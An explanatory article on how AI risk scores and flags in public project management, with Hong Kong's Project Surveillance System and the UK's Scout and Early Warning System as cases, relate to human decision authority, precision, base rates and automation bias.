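# AI risk flags in project management: which decisions may rest on a model score and which need human review

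## What a project risk flag is and what decisions can follow it

A project risk flag is a warning that software raises when a model's score for a project, or for one task inside it, crosses a set threshold. Governments and companies that run hundreds of projects at once use these flags to find the few that will probably finish late or cost more than planned. The flags are part of project controls, the work of measuring a project's cost, progress and risk against its plan and forecasting the outcome. A flag does not come with decision authority, which is the power of a named person or office to commit an organisation to a course of action. Responses to a flag range from a phone call to the first step towards ending a contract, which needs far better evidence than a call does.

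### From project data to a warning

A risk flag is based on the data a project records. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (2025) lists logs of who and what is working where, progress updates, accumulating costs, and change orders. A model trained on many finished projects with known outcomes picks out the patterns that tended to come before trouble, then turns a live project's data into a score. The score may be a probability of overrunning or a forecast of the final cost, which project managers call an estimate at completion. Managers used such estimates to decide how much corrective action a project needs well before machine learning arrived. Researchers including Ottaviani, Ballesteros-Pérez and Narbaev, in *Automated machine learning pipeline for robust project cost and duration forecasting*, now use machine learning to produce them.

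The last step is to set the thresholds that turn a score into a flag. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Association for Project Management (APM), a British professional body, describes the thresholds in a system for Hong Kong's public works. The software compares a project's spending over time with that of past projects. Spending below the 5th percentile or above the 95th gets a red flag, spending from the 5th to the 30th or from the 70th to the 95th gets an amber one, and the middle is green. People chose these percentiles, and different ones would have produced different flags. If new projects spend much as past ones did, about one in ten will be red and half will be amber, regardless of how many are actually in trouble.

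An earlier cut-off usually defines the problem itself, such as how late a project must be to count as delayed. *Mind the Long Tail* (2026), on delays in business processes, tests its method under two definitions of delay, one stricter than the other. It also points out that delay detection reduces a forecast of time to a yes or no, so better flags do not imply better estimates of the time remaining. A week's slip and a year's slip can raise the same flag, as can a confident forecast and an uncertain one. According to *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks*, most machine-learning models in this field give a single figure with no range around it.

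### Scores, written findings and causes

A reviewer can give a language model, the technology behind chatbots, a stack of progress reports, ask what might go wrong, and get back a list of concerns in fluent prose. The UK government has a tool of this kind, Assure Assist (formerly Scout), for the teams that review its major projects. Those teams spend days on bundles of up to 150 documents, according to *Supporting assurance reviews for government's infrastructure projects*, an archived government page.

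Risk scores and written warnings need different checks. An analyst can check a score by waiting for the projects to finish and counting how often a red flag preceded an overrun. A written warning such as "the piling contractor may be late" has no such track record, so the analyst has to check it against the document it came from. The Hong Kong Development Bureau's *Inventory of Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology in Capital Works Projects* (2026) requires tools that search and summarise site records to show links to the source, so that users can verify the output. A language model can also write "70% risk of delay", but that figure has no track record either until someone has compared a few hundred like it with what happened.

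Even a well-tested score predicts trouble without identifying its cause. The system gave a red flag to one Hong Kong project that had spent 1% of its money almost 29% of the way through its planned duration. The slow spending could have been due to bad ground, a late design, a contractor short of staff, or invoices that had not arrived yet. The project's own team expected spending to catch up in later years. Cash flow alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, which call for different responses. Extra money would not fix a late design, for example, and late invoices need no remedy. *What if?* (2024), a paper on supply chains, finds that models predicting risk in that field also leave practitioners to search for the causes. It proposes pairing these models with causal inference, a family of statistical methods for estimating the effects of an intervention.

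### Five hundred projects

An invented organisation has 500 projects under way, of which 50 will overrun their budgets and 450 will not. The base rate, which is the share of all projects that have the problem, flagged or not, is therefore 10%. That is realistic, since Oxford Global Projects' *AI in action* (2022) gives the same figure for Hong Kong.

The model flags 80% of the 50 projects that overrun, which makes 40 true flags and leaves 10 overruns unflagged. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 450 sound projects, which adds 45 false flags and brings the total to 85. Precision, the share of flagged projects that have the problem, is 40 divided by 85, or 47%.

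Many people who heard that a model "catches 80% of overruns and wrongly flags only 10% of sound projects" would expect its flags to be right most of the time. They are wrong more often than right, because sound projects outnumber troubled ones nine to one, and a small slice of a big group can exceed a large slice of a small group. In general, with base rate *b*, share of troubled projects caught *s*, and share of sound projects wrongly flagged *f*:

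precision = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The flag is still worth having because a flagged project has a 47% chance of overrunning, compared with 10% for projects overall. Among the 415 projects without a flag, the chance is 2.4%, which is low but still means ten overruns without warning.

Precision changes with the base rate, even if the model is equally good. If 2% of the 500 projects overrun, the same model gives 8 true flags and 49 false ones, a precision of 14%. If 30% overrun, it gives 120 true flags and 35 false ones, a precision of 77%. A supplier's precision figure from one client's portfolio may therefore be a poor guide to the precision another client will get. APM reports that Hong Kong's red flags for overspending were right 69% of the time, which is impressive because flags assigned at random were right only 3% of the time.

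The right base rate depends on what the flag predicts. NISTA (2026), the UK body that oversees major government projects, counted 34 red ratings among 189 projects in its annual report, or 18%. But its Early Warning System flags projects at risk of *moving* to red, so the relevant base rate is the share that newly turn red in a given period, which is probably smaller. The outcome is itself a rating, usually given by the official responsible for the project, and NISTA adds that a red rating does not mean failure. A correct flag therefore predicts a loss of confidence, which may or may not end in an overrun.

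### Moving the threshold

The organisation can lower its threshold to catch more overruns, which also produces more false flags, or raise it and accept more misses. The middle row below shows the example above, and the other two rows are similar invented examples.

| Threshold | True flags | False flags | Overruns missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 135 | 3 | 26% |
| Middle | 40 | 45 | 10 | 47% |
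| High | 25 | 9 | 25 | 74% |

Which row is right depends on how many flagged projects the organisation can review. If properly reviewing one takes two working days, the low threshold requires 364 days of work and the high one 68. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, a preprint on how regulation treats such tools, argues that relying on human review is misplaced unless the organisation states its review capacity as a number and compares it with the volume of output to be reviewed. An organisation with 100 review days a year would be unable to properly review most of its flags at the low threshold.

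The choice of threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. In *Learning Burst-Aware Early Warning Models for Capacity Stress under AI Workload Surges* (2026), a study of data centres, the chosen threshold catches 91% of the episodes in which demand strains capacity, but nearly half the alarms are false. The paper treats this as acceptable because responding to an alarm means pausing some background jobs, while a missed episode can lead to an outage.

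Let *p* be the probability that a project will overrun, *L* the loss that an action would avert if it does, and *C* the cost of the action. The action is worth taking when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C* ÷ *L*. A review that costs £2,000 and might avert a £200,000 loss is worth doing at any probability above 1%. Ending a contract at a cost of £5 million to avert a £6 million loss needs a probability above 83%. A typical flag from the worked example, at 47%, would justify the review but not ending the contract, so one threshold cannot serve every decision. A believable estimate of *L* also depends on whether the action suits the cause of the overrun, which the flag does not identify.

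*When Does Machine Learning Beat Value Sorting?* (2026), a study of delayed shipments, argues that good prediction alone is not a policy for intervening. It says a model should have to beat what the organisation could do without one, such as checking the most valuable shipments first. The equivalent test for projects would be whether reviewing the 85 projects the model flags works better than reviewing the 85 with the largest budgets.

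### The ladder of decisions

Much of the AI in project risk work is used before anyone commits money. Fossati (2025) compared fourteen literature reviews in a master's thesis, *AI-Enabled and Data-Driven Decision Support Systems for Project Risk Management*, and found that AI is used mainly to identify, analyse and monitor risks. The decisions that follow can be roughly ordered from cheap and easy to undo to expensive and hard to undo. Titles and limits vary between organisations, so the right-hand column gives only the usual arrangement.

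| Decision | What it changes | Who usually holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| Look closer | Nothing yet; someone checks the data behind the score | Project controls staff or the project manager |
| Hold a meeting | Where managers spend their time | The project manager, or a senior manager for serious cases |
| Revise the forecast | The expected final cost or finish date | The project manager |
| Release contingency money | How much of the reserve is left | The project manager up to a limit, then senior posts, then the board |
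| Change the working schedule | The order of tasks, crews and deliveries | The manager running the work; the sponsor or board if approved dates move |
| Vary the contract | The work, price or time the parties agreed | The client's authorised representative |
| Terminate the contract | Whether the work goes on under that contract at all | A senior officer with express authority, normally with legal advice |

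Letting software revise a forecast can affect other decisions that depend on it. At Crossrail, the railway built under central London, the project manager had to forecast the final cost realistically and decide how to use contingency, the money held back for risks, to soften any increase. *Contingency Management* (Macharg, 2016) explains that managers could draw on this money themselves, but only within limits the board had set for each post. Requests for larger sums went to more senior managers and ultimately to the board. A model that revised the forecast would change the figure these people use to decide what to spend, even though it would not spend anything itself.

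More than one party may also control the money set aside for project risks. EFCOG's *DOE G 413.3-20 Change Control Management*, a set of slides on a US Department of Energy guide, separates a management reserve, which the contractor controls, from contingency, which the department controls. The department has since replaced the guide's parent order. A flag on a project with both funds does not determine which one should cover the risk.

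Who can decide on a schedule change depends on whether it affects the working plan or the approved one. The site manager can move a crew from one task to another next Tuesday as part of daily work. Moving the approved completion date is a change to the project, and under APM's *Change control* the project professional evaluates such a change and makes a recommendation, which the sponsor or a governance board approves, rejects or defers. Software could technically move the crew on its own, but APM's *AI safety in projects* says that a system which reschedules resources without human review has stopped being an analytical tool and become "an autonomous actor", and that it needs its own rules on scope, override and record-keeping.

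A contract variation, called a change order or modification in the US, is a binding change to the work, price or time agreed in a contract. The other party has rights, and under the law or the contract, only certain people may make the change. Under *43.102 Policy* (2026) in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs US government purchasing, only contracting officers acting within their authority may execute a modification. Other officials must not act in a way that leads the contractor to believe they can bind the government. An automatic message that reads like an instruction could give a contractor that impression. Contracts Finder's *Schedule 22*, from a British public contract, bars the supplier from implementing a change until the client has signed and issued an authorisation note, unless the contract provides otherwise.

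Construction contracts also use the phrase "early warning", but there it means a notice that something may affect cost, time or quality, not a software alert. The notice does not by itself change anyone's right to payment.

The rewritten text of FAR Part 43 refers to a specialist "termination contracting officer" and distinguishes termination for default from termination for the government's convenience. Which ground applies matters to both the government and the contractor. A model's forecast that a contractor will be late does not by itself establish that the contractor has defaulted.

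### How people misread flags

A person makes most of the decisions that can follow a risk flag, and can go wrong by trusting the flag too much or too little.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe it as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes the EU's AI Act, which refers to "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, and *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits Mosier and colleagues with their standard names.

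A commission error is following a wrong flag. For example, a station refurbishment is flagged red for overspending because the client paid for the lifts in advance at a discount. The manager has the invoice and knows the project is sound, but cuts the scope anyway because of the flag. An omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a road scheme, one of the ten misses in the worked example, stays green because its cash flow looks normal. The ground survey in the project file reports contaminated soil, but the reviewer never opens the file because the scheme is green.

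Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject a model's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, notes that this can persist after people have seen evidence that the model performs better. For example, a hospital manager might dismiss a model's risk flag on a new wing because software cannot understand a hospital, even though the manager's own cost forecasts have been too low for three years running and the model's have been close. The manager leaves the forecast unchanged, and the wing goes over budget.

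Both faults are hard to detect from a log of decisions. With 85 flags at 47% precision, a reviewer who investigated and judged every case correctly would reject 45 of them, more than half. Someone who saw only the totals could mistake that for algorithm aversion. A colleague who accepted all 85 would look cooperative but would have accepted 45 false flags.

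## How Hong Kong sends flagged public works projects to senior managers

In Hong Kong, the colour of a project's risk flag determines the seniority of the officials who review the project. The head of a works department reviews its amber projects, and red ones go to a meeting under the Permanent Secretary for Development (Works), the top civil servant for public construction. The flags come from the Project Surveillance System (PSS), which the government's Development Bureau has used since October 2018 on "Category A" projects. According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), these are projects that are ready to go to tender and whose cost estimate the legislature's Finance Committee has approved.

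### What counts as normal spending

The PSS began as a set of graphs. It was based on 20 years of cash-flow data from completed projects, according to *Recent Consultancy Projects*, the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's page on its work for clients. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects later helped add the AI. It studied HK$450 billion of spending on projects with a combined duration of 2,700 years. The Development Bureau's *Overview of Hong Kong construction cost and prevailing cost management measures* (2024) reports about 600 projects in the system. If those are the same projects, they lasted four and a half years on average.

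For each year of a project, the software calculates the cash flow as a percentage of the final cost and of the originally planned cost. Data from many finished projects give a normal range of spending for each stage, and a live project's percentile is its place in that range. A project at the 96th percentile has spent a larger share of its money than 96% of comparable projects had at the same stage.

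The choice of which projects to compare affects every flag. APM reports that spending patterns differed between buildings and other works, between buildings above and below 150 metres, and between other works planned to last more or less than six years. The system therefore does not compare a ten-year tunnel with a two-year road scheme, but four groups are still coarse. PolyU describes the works departments' feedback as positive but says the system needs to be reviewed for different project types and forms of contract, and that hospitals need a separate curve.

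The form of contract affects when the contractor gets paid. The share of Hong Kong's public works contracts that use the New Engineering Contract (NEC), a standard form, rose from 22% in 2017 to 75% in 2023, according to the Development Bureau. Only about 100 of the more than 620 NEC contracts since 2009 had final accounts by mid-2024, so most of the finished projects behind the curves probably ran under older forms of contract. A healthy new project could therefore look abnormal just because its payments follow a different timetable.

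### Who reviews which flag

According to APM, there are more than 500 projects. If 500 projects follow the same spending patterns as past ones, the percentile bands would produce the following workload.

| Flag | Place among past projects | Expected number | Who deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Below the 5th percentile or above the 95th | 50 | A senior leadership meeting under the Permanent Secretary |
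| Amber | 5th to 30th, or 70th to 95th | 250 | The head of the works department |
| Green | 30th to 70th | 200 | No extra review |

Together, the red and amber flags would mark 300 projects for extra attention, or 60% of the portfolio. Spread evenly over five works departments, the 250 amber projects would give each head 50 to review. At two working days per review, one round would take each head 100 working days, so their staff presumably do most of the checking. If the meeting lasted two hours and covered all 50 red projects, each would get less than two and a half minutes. Half of the red flags would be for spending too slowly, which is a different problem from running out of money.

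A government could reduce the number of reviews by narrowing the amber band, even if no project improved. The set of 50 red projects changes over time. A project that is green this year may be red next year, so more than one in ten projects will probably turn red at some point before they finish.

What the reviewers do with a flag is up to them. According to APM, heads of department took "recovery actions" on amber projects, and the bureau gave both colours more support and attention from its leaders. The flag itself does not alter a contract or a budget. A contract variation goes through a separate procedure, which the Legislative Council's *Measures to enhance and uplift the performance of public works projects* (2025) sets out for variations of HK$1.4 million or more:

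1. The project team explains why it needs the variation and what it would do to the construction cost, the construction period and later running costs.
2. The Project Strategy and Governance Office, a unit of the bureau that did not design the project, reviews whether the variation is good value and gives independent advice.
3. The Controlling Officer, the official who answers for the spending, decides whether to issue the variation, taking into account the advice and the funds available.

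A PSS score has no formal part in these steps. If a project needs more than its approved estimate, the government must ask the Finance Committee for the extra money. A red flag can prompt discussions that lead to a variation, but the case for the variation must rest on the ground conditions, the design or whatever else has changed on site.

### One red project, two budgets

The project from the previous section that had spent 1% of its money was one year, or 29%, into its planned duration of three and a half years. APM says that after a red flag like this one, the senior team would probably examine how well founded the project team's forecast of faster spending was.

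APM first gives the project an approved estimate of HK$5.2 billion, and the team spent 1% of that, HK$52 million, in the first year. To finish on time and spend the full estimate, it would have to spend about HK$2.1 billion a year for the remaining two and a half years, roughly 40 times as much as in the first. Construction spending usually starts slowly, so a steep rise is normal, but this one is worth examining, and the officials would want to know whether the contractor had the people and the finished drawings to achieve it.

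A few lines later APM gives the same project a budget of HK$4.0 billion and says the AI forecasts a final cost of HK$5.1 billion. That is 28% over the HK$4.0 billion budget but 2% under the earlier figure of HK$5.2 billion. APM does not explain why the budgets differ. One possible reason is that departments record a new estimate each time a project moves up a category, so a project can have several budgets over its life. Until someone establishes which budget was in force, the example cannot show that the AI foresaw an overrun. Spending was abnormally slow under either budget, so the red flag does not depend on which one applied.

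### How accurate the flags are

APM reports 69% accuracy for red overspending flags, against 3% for random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the bands. Random flags are right as often as the problem occurs, so three in every 100 projects should have it. Five in 100 would be above the 95th percentile and flagged red. Even if those five included all three, only 60% of the flags would be right.

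Either the test used fewer red flags than the published band implies, or the 69% is something other than the precision of the flags, possibly the share of serious overspends that the model caught. A manager would need to know whether the figure is the precision or the share caught, because the two can differ widely, as in the earlier example of 500 projects.

The base rate of overruns is uncertain too. In the Oxford Global Projects study, 10% of projects overran their budgets. The Development Bureau reports that only 16 of about 550 projects approved over ten legislative sessions, or 3%, had to ask for more money, but the 550 include projects still under construction, some of which may yet need more.

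APM does not say whether the developers tested the model on projects it had not learned from. This matters because a model can do well on its own training data by memorising it. APM also does not say how early the flags came. An overspend is much easier to predict in a project's last year, when most of the bills are in, than in its first.

Ricky Lau, the Permanent Secretary for Development (Works), chairs the meeting on red projects and co-wrote the Oxford Global Projects study with four others. The figures may still be right, but they are not an independent evaluation because he had a stake in the results.

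A second model, a deep neural network, forecasts a project's final cost from the progress achieved, the planned duration and the share of the approved budget spent so far. APM gives the model's error as 8% either way on the cost of the whole portfolio. Forecasts for single projects could be much less accurate, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in a total. If 500 projects of equal size each had a typical error of 50%, and the errors were independent, the error on the total would be about 2%.

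A simple rule might also predict the total cost as accurately as the neural network. The Legislative Council paper covers 510 projects whose final accounts closed over ten legislative sessions. They had approved estimates of HK$193 billion and cost HK$173 billion, or 90%. Forecasting 90% of the approved estimate for every project would have predicted the total almost exactly. The 90% figure is chosen in hindsight, but underspending was a known pattern in Hong Kong. The rule could not identify the few projects that overrun, so the neural network's value depends on its accuracy for individual projects, which the 8% does not measure.

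### The comparison with earned value

Long before the PSS, project managers used earned value management to spot trouble from cost and progress data. It compares three amounts at a given date: the budgeted cost of the work that should be done by then (planned value), the budgeted cost of the work actually done (earned value), and what that work has cost (actual cost). In a February 2023 comment under APM's article, Ian Heptinstall wrote that the AI's variables seemed essentially the same as those of earned value, and asked how the two methods compared. Heptinstall added that the study's two cases showed actual cost but not planned or earned value.

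The objection is reasonable because APM reports a comparison with random flags, and no competent manager picks projects at random. Earned value may even be more informative than the PSS in one respect, because it can distinguish late invoices from late work, which a cash-flow curve cannot. Suppose a project's plan called for HK$15 million of work by today and the client has paid HK$1 million. If the contractor has done HK$14 million of work but has not invoiced for most of it, earned value is HK$14 million and the project is nearly on schedule. If the contractor has done only HK$1 million of work, earned value is HK$1 million and the project is badly late.

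The PSS has two advantages over earned value. It uses payment records that the government already keeps, while earned value needs someone to measure the work done on every project. It also compares a project with how similar ones actually went, rather than with the project's own plan, which may have been unrealistic from the start. The neural network is closer to earned value than the flags are because it also takes progress as an input. A useful test would apply the PSS and earned value to the same projects on the same dates and compare how many of the later overruns each found for the same number of reviews.

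### The claimed saving of EUR 1.5 billion

APM says the bureau has "optimized project budget allocations" by 10% since the AI tools came in, saving nearly EUR 1.5 billion a year across more than 500 projects. It does not say what the saving is measured against. At the exchange rates of the time, EUR 1.5 billion was roughly HK$12 billion to HK$13 billion, or about 15% of the HK$85 billion that Hong Kong spent on capital works in 2023-24, so the 10% must refer to some other total.

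Official savings of a similar size do exist, but they come from the Project Strategy and Governance Office, which examines designs and estimates before the legislature approves the money. In the Development Bureau's *Replies to supplementary written questions raised by Legislative Council Members*, a legislator cites a saving of HK$13 billion in 2022-23 on projects first estimated at HK$95 billion. The bureau adds HK$20 billion for the following year and HK$11.6 billion for 2024-25. The bureau's *Controlling expenditure on public works projects* gives a running total of HK$190 billion, or 16% of what the sponsoring bureaux had originally proposed.

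APM's figure is probably not the HK$13 billion, because readers were already commenting on APM's article in February 2023, before that financial year had ended. No official paper attributes the vetting savings to the PSS, which monitors projects after approval. The baseline is also generous, because a large saving is easy to record when a department starts with a high estimate.

A smaller budget also doesn't show that a project cost less. Hong Kong's projects typically finish 15% under budget, so a 10% cut in allocations would, for most projects, only release money that would have gone unspent. That is still worthwhile, because it lets other projects start sooner. To show that the PSS lowers costs, the bureau would have to compare similar projects with and without it.

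Delays have fallen while the system has been in use. The Legislative Council paper puts the average delay of projects completed in the past five years at about six months, roughly three months less than five years earlier. The bureau introduced several other reforms in the same period and does not credit the improvement to the PSS.

### The 2026 rule on AI in public works

The bureau has since moved towards a shared data platform. In *Hong Kong takes a platform approach to spawn innovations* (Thian, 2025), bureau official Frankie Fung describes AI that looks for early signs of overruns or delays in payment patterns and project progress. The platform covers more than 200 projects, worth HK$600 billion, and over 700 officials use it. The bureau now draws on more than 800 completed projects for its early-warning predictions.

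In March 2026 the Development Bureau made AI compulsory on larger contracts. Its circular to works departments, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology* (2026), applies to works contracts with an estimate above HK$30 million and consultancies above HK$15 million that go out to tender or invitation from 1 June 2026. Hong Kong has no overarching AI law, as Pinsent Masons' *AI set to drive construction in Hong Kong SAR* notes, so much of the regulation comes from contract terms like these.

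The circular's inventory lists three compulsory uses, none for flagging risk. Consultants must use AI or other automation to design foundations and earth-retaining structures. AI must also be used to check tender documents against standard clauses, and to search site records and draft reports from them. The last use could affect the PSS indirectly, because a head of department who questions an amber flag may consult a progress report drafted with AI.

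Under the circular, the client must evaluate the consultant's or contractor's AI proposal against the Hong Kong Development Bureau inventory before accepting it, and only an officer of directorate rank D2 or above may grant an exemption. The circular is much less clear about who approves the tools' output. The inventory requires a report on how AI improved the design, including the time saved. A summary of the tender check goes to the client "for Client's checking", while a summary of how AI helped with site records goes only "for information". Under the inventory, users are expected to verify search results against the sources, but it does not name a person who must approve an output or require a written reason for accepting one. Existing circulars stay in force, so the usual rules on who signs off a design or a tender presumably still apply.

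The government has been more explicit about another system, a planned "AI city brain" that will combine departments' data to help them respond to extreme weather and emergencies. 陳 (2026) reports in *「AI城市大腦」系統建議須經人手驗證* that the Secretary for Security said people would have to check all of its suggestions.

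## The UK government's AI tools for reviewing major projects

The UK's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA) has two AI tools that help officials decide what to examine on a major project. Its Early Warning System flags projects that may soon get a red rating, and Scout, now called Assure Assist, uses a project's documents to suggest lines of enquiry to reviewers. People still rate the project and decide what happens to it. The government reports that Scout is over 90% accurate, but that figure measures how well it agrees with human reviewers, not how well it predicts which projects fail. No accuracy figure for the Early Warning System appears to be public.

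### How an assurance review works

An assurance review is a short examination of a project by experienced people who do not work on it. The main type is the gate review. NISTA numbers these from 0 to 5, starting with a strategic assessment and ending with a check on whether the finished project delivers its benefits. Gate 3 comes at the investment decision. NISTA's *Undertaking Project and Programme Assurance Reviews* (2026) sets out the main steps for the reviewers:

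1. At a planning meeting of about three hours, the review team meets the senior responsible owner, the official who answers for the project. They agree on the terms of reference, the people to interview and the documents the team needs.
2. The reviewers read the documents alongside a workbook for that gate, and pick out the areas they want to probe.
3. They interview the project's staff and others with a stake in it, and compare the answers with the documents. They normally discuss their emerging findings with the owner at the end of each day.
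4. The team agrees on a red, amber or green rating, called the Stage Gate Assessment, and writes its recommendations. The owner can correct factual errors but cannot negotiate the colour.
5. The owner receives the final report within five working days of the end of the review.

Scout belongs in step 2. The Early Warning System can be useful before step 1, when officials are deciding which projects need attention.

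### Who rates a project and who decides

A green assessment means the review team thinks the project is ready for its next stage. Amber means it can proceed if it meets certain conditions by set dates. Red means it should not proceed until its major problems are under control and someone has confirmed that it is still viable.

The team can recommend stopping a project but has no authority to stop one. NISTA describes its role as "purely advisory". A red assessment goes to the accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending, and to officials in the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, who agree on the next steps. The reviewers and the owner also discuss whether to hold a follow-up review, which should take place within 8 to 10 weeks.

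Departments remain accountable for their projects, and NISTA notes that the Treasury often requires a review before it formally approves one. For the riskiest projects, such as the HS2 railway and the Sizewell C nuclear power station, a Mega Project Decision Panel makes the investment decisions. According to NISTA's *Becoming an Assurance Reviewer for the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority* (2026), reviews often inform the award of contracts and have led to the end of some failing programmes. A question that Scout suggests could therefore affect a contract, but only after reviewers have investigated it, written it up and persuaded the decision-makers.

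Projects get a second rating, the Delivery Confidence Assessment, which estimates how likely a project is to meet its objectives on time and within cost. The senior responsible owner updates it every quarter. If NISTA has actively supported the project or independent reviewers have examined it in the past six months, NISTA publishes its own rating instead. A published amber rating may therefore be an outsider's judgement or the owner's opinion of their own project.

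| Stage | Who acts | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly data and confidence rating | The senior responsible owner and the department | None |
| Choosing projects for closer attention | NISTA or the department | Early Warning System |
| Reading before a review | The review team | Scout |
| Interviews, rating and report | The review team | None |
| Funding, contracts, stopping or continuing | The department, the Treasury or a decision panel | None |

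### How Scout suggests lines of enquiry

Scout compares a project's documents with the criteria that reviewers already use. According to the Cabinet Office's *IPA scout*, the public page for the tool's code, Scout uses a language model to evaluate the documents against each criterion and stores the results for reviewers to explore. The software first splits the documents into segments and summarises them, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Scout (GOV.UK)*. It keeps the segments and summaries in a database that can find relevant passages quickly.

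For example, one criterion might be whether a project has set aside enough money for its main risks. If the risk register puts the likely cost of bad ground at £40 million but the budget has only £15 million in reserve, Scout could list the gap as a possible problem. A reviewer could check both figures through Scout's links to the relevant pages, and might then learn that a separate fund covers the other £25 million, or that nobody had noticed the gap.

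Scout can analyse a full bundle of 150 documents in under five minutes. This speed matters because most reviews set aside only one day for reading. A reviewer who read the full bundle in a working day of seven and a half hours would have three minutes for each document. Team leaders can divide the documents among the reviewers, but then the person who reads the budget may never see the risk register.

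In June 2025, after tests with several review teams, the government reported that Scout halves preparation time. For a team of four who each spend one day preparing, that would save two working days in total. This saving is small for projects whose average whole-life cost is about £4.9 billion, because a single missed problem could cost far more than the reviewers' time. It would be more valuable if the team spent the two days on extra interviews or on checking the source pages for Scout's suggestions.

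### What "over 90% accurate" measures

The government says Scout is over 90% accurate in mimicking human judgement when it establishes lines of enquiry, and elsewhere gives the figure as 92.5%. It does not explain how it calculated this accuracy, and its description could fit two quite different results.

Suppose reviewers working without the tool raise 20 lines of enquiry on a project. Scout suggests 40, and the reviewers consider 37 of them (92.5%) appropriate. But those 37 include only 15 (75%) of the 20 that the reviewers raised themselves. A team that relied on Scout alone would miss the other five, even though the tool was "92.5% accurate".

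A tool can also score well by suggesting questions that suit almost any project. In 2023, 89% of major projects had an amber or red rating for on-time delivery, according to *Supporting assurance reviews for government's infrastructure projects*. Reviewers would rarely object to software that always suggested asking about the schedule, even if it had not analysed any documents. A fairer test would compare Scout with a standard list of questions from the gate workbook.

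Neither calculation includes project outcomes. If Scout and the reviewers both raised a question about staffing and the project then failed because of a flawed design, the question would still count as a success. Agreement with reviewers is a reasonable first test for a tool meant to save them time, because irrelevant points would waste it. Evidence that Scout helps prevent failures would have to come from projects that have had time to succeed or fail.

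### Problems that neither Scout nor the reviewers raise

The table below shows how a test of agreement would treat a problem that later damages a project.

| | Reviewers raised it | Reviewers did not raise it |
|---|---|---|
| **Scout raised it** | Agreement | An error, unless the reviewers accept it as a useful addition |
| **Scout did not raise it** | A miss by Scout | Nobody records it |

The bottom-right case is the most worrying because a high score would not reveal it. For example, a department might be replacing its payroll system when the only two engineers who understand the old one plan to retire before the switch. No document mentions their plans. The reviewers ask about vacancies, hear that every post is filled and move on. Scout has nothing to find, and the problem emerges a year later when nobody can transfer the data.

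Scout and the reviewers are likely to share some blind spots because they use the same workbooks and documents, which the review team agrees with the project. Interviews let the reviewers go beyond those documents. They matter even more for digital services that teams develop in small steps, where reviewers rely more on observation and contact with the team than on reports, according to NISTA's *Guide on Assurance for Agile Delivery of Digital Services* (2026). Scout could make a shared blind spot worse if reviewers made an omission error by assuming that a topic it had not raised was safe.

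Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. *Identifying and acting on early warning signs in complex projects* reports on research by Klakegg, Williams and colleagues (2010) into project assessments in Australia, Norway and the UK. Their literature review confirmed that people are generally not very good at spotting early warning signs. Software that imitated human reviewers perfectly would miss the same signs. Some of Scout's "errors" could be its most valuable suggestions, if they point to real problems that the reviewers overlooked.

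NISTA could look for these problems by taking projects that later went badly wrong and checking whether their early reviews had raised the cause. It could then run Scout on the documents from that time. The test would be fairer with less publicised projects, because a language model may have learned from news reports how famous ones turned out.

### What the Early Warning System predicts

In June 2025 the government said that users of the Government Reporting Integration Platform (GRIP), which collects data on government projects, would soon get an early-warning tool. The tool would use historical data to predict when a project might need to change course. It appears to be the Early Warning System that NISTA launched in 2025-26. Grindlay (2026), NISTA's lead data scientist, describes that system as machine learning in *Hacking major projects* and lists it separately from Scout.

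The system forecasts red ratings from data that departments already report. NISTA says it is embedding the tool in its existing review processes and wants to offer support before problems become serious. NISTA does not specify who must respond to a flag or how quickly, whereas Hong Kong assigns each colour to a particular level of official. A flag might reasonably prompt a call to the project team or an earlier review, but it does not change the project's rating.

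NISTA says the tool has already proved helpful, particularly for projects that NISTA is not actively monitoring. A flag can add more for these projects because no outsider has looked at them recently. But their owners supply the ratings, so the system has to predict whether owners will rate their own projects red. If an owner stays optimistic while a project deteriorates, a correct warning can look false.

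A flag can also affect the rating it is meant to predict. Suppose the system flags a project that its owner rates amber, and NISTA sends in a review team. The reviewers find serious problems, and NISTA changes the rating to red. The flag looks correct, but without it the owner might have reported amber for another year. If NISTA's support fixes the problems instead, the project stays amber and the flag looks wrong, even though it led NISTA to real problems.

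NISTA could reduce this difficulty by running the system in the background for a year and keeping its flags from the people who choose and review projects. It could then compare the flags with ratings from independent reviewers. However, some projects would miss a warning that might have helped them. A test on old data would avoid that problem, but the old ratings would still include many from the projects' owners.

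Even a good test would have few cases. The number of red projects rose from 31 to 34 in the year to March 2026, and one of the previous year's 31 moved to green, so at least four of the 34 were newly red. Some of those may have been new to the portfolio, with no earlier rating to deteriorate from. If six projects turned red in a year, the system would have caught 83% of them by flagging five, but only 67% by flagging four.

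The government has since cut the portfolio sharply, to about 80 projects from April 2026, according to NISTA's *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities*. Departments now manage reviews of the projects that left. Those that still need Treasury approval are expected to share data with NISTA, so the system could in principle cover them too. It might be most useful for these projects, since central government now examines them less closely. However, projects still in the portfolio must generally cost more than £1 billion over their lives, and a model trained on the old, broader portfolio may be less accurate on them.

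### Where the tools stand in late 2026

Official descriptions of Scout's status differ. An archived government page from July 2026 lists it as in testing, while the government has also called it stable and ready to support reviews of major projects. On its undated code page, the Cabinet Office still labels Scout an incubation project and encourages teams to evaluate its performance before using it in their reviews. The government has closed the wider data and AI programme that supported Scout and expects departments to make such tools part of their ordinary work. It has not published how many reviews have used Scout.

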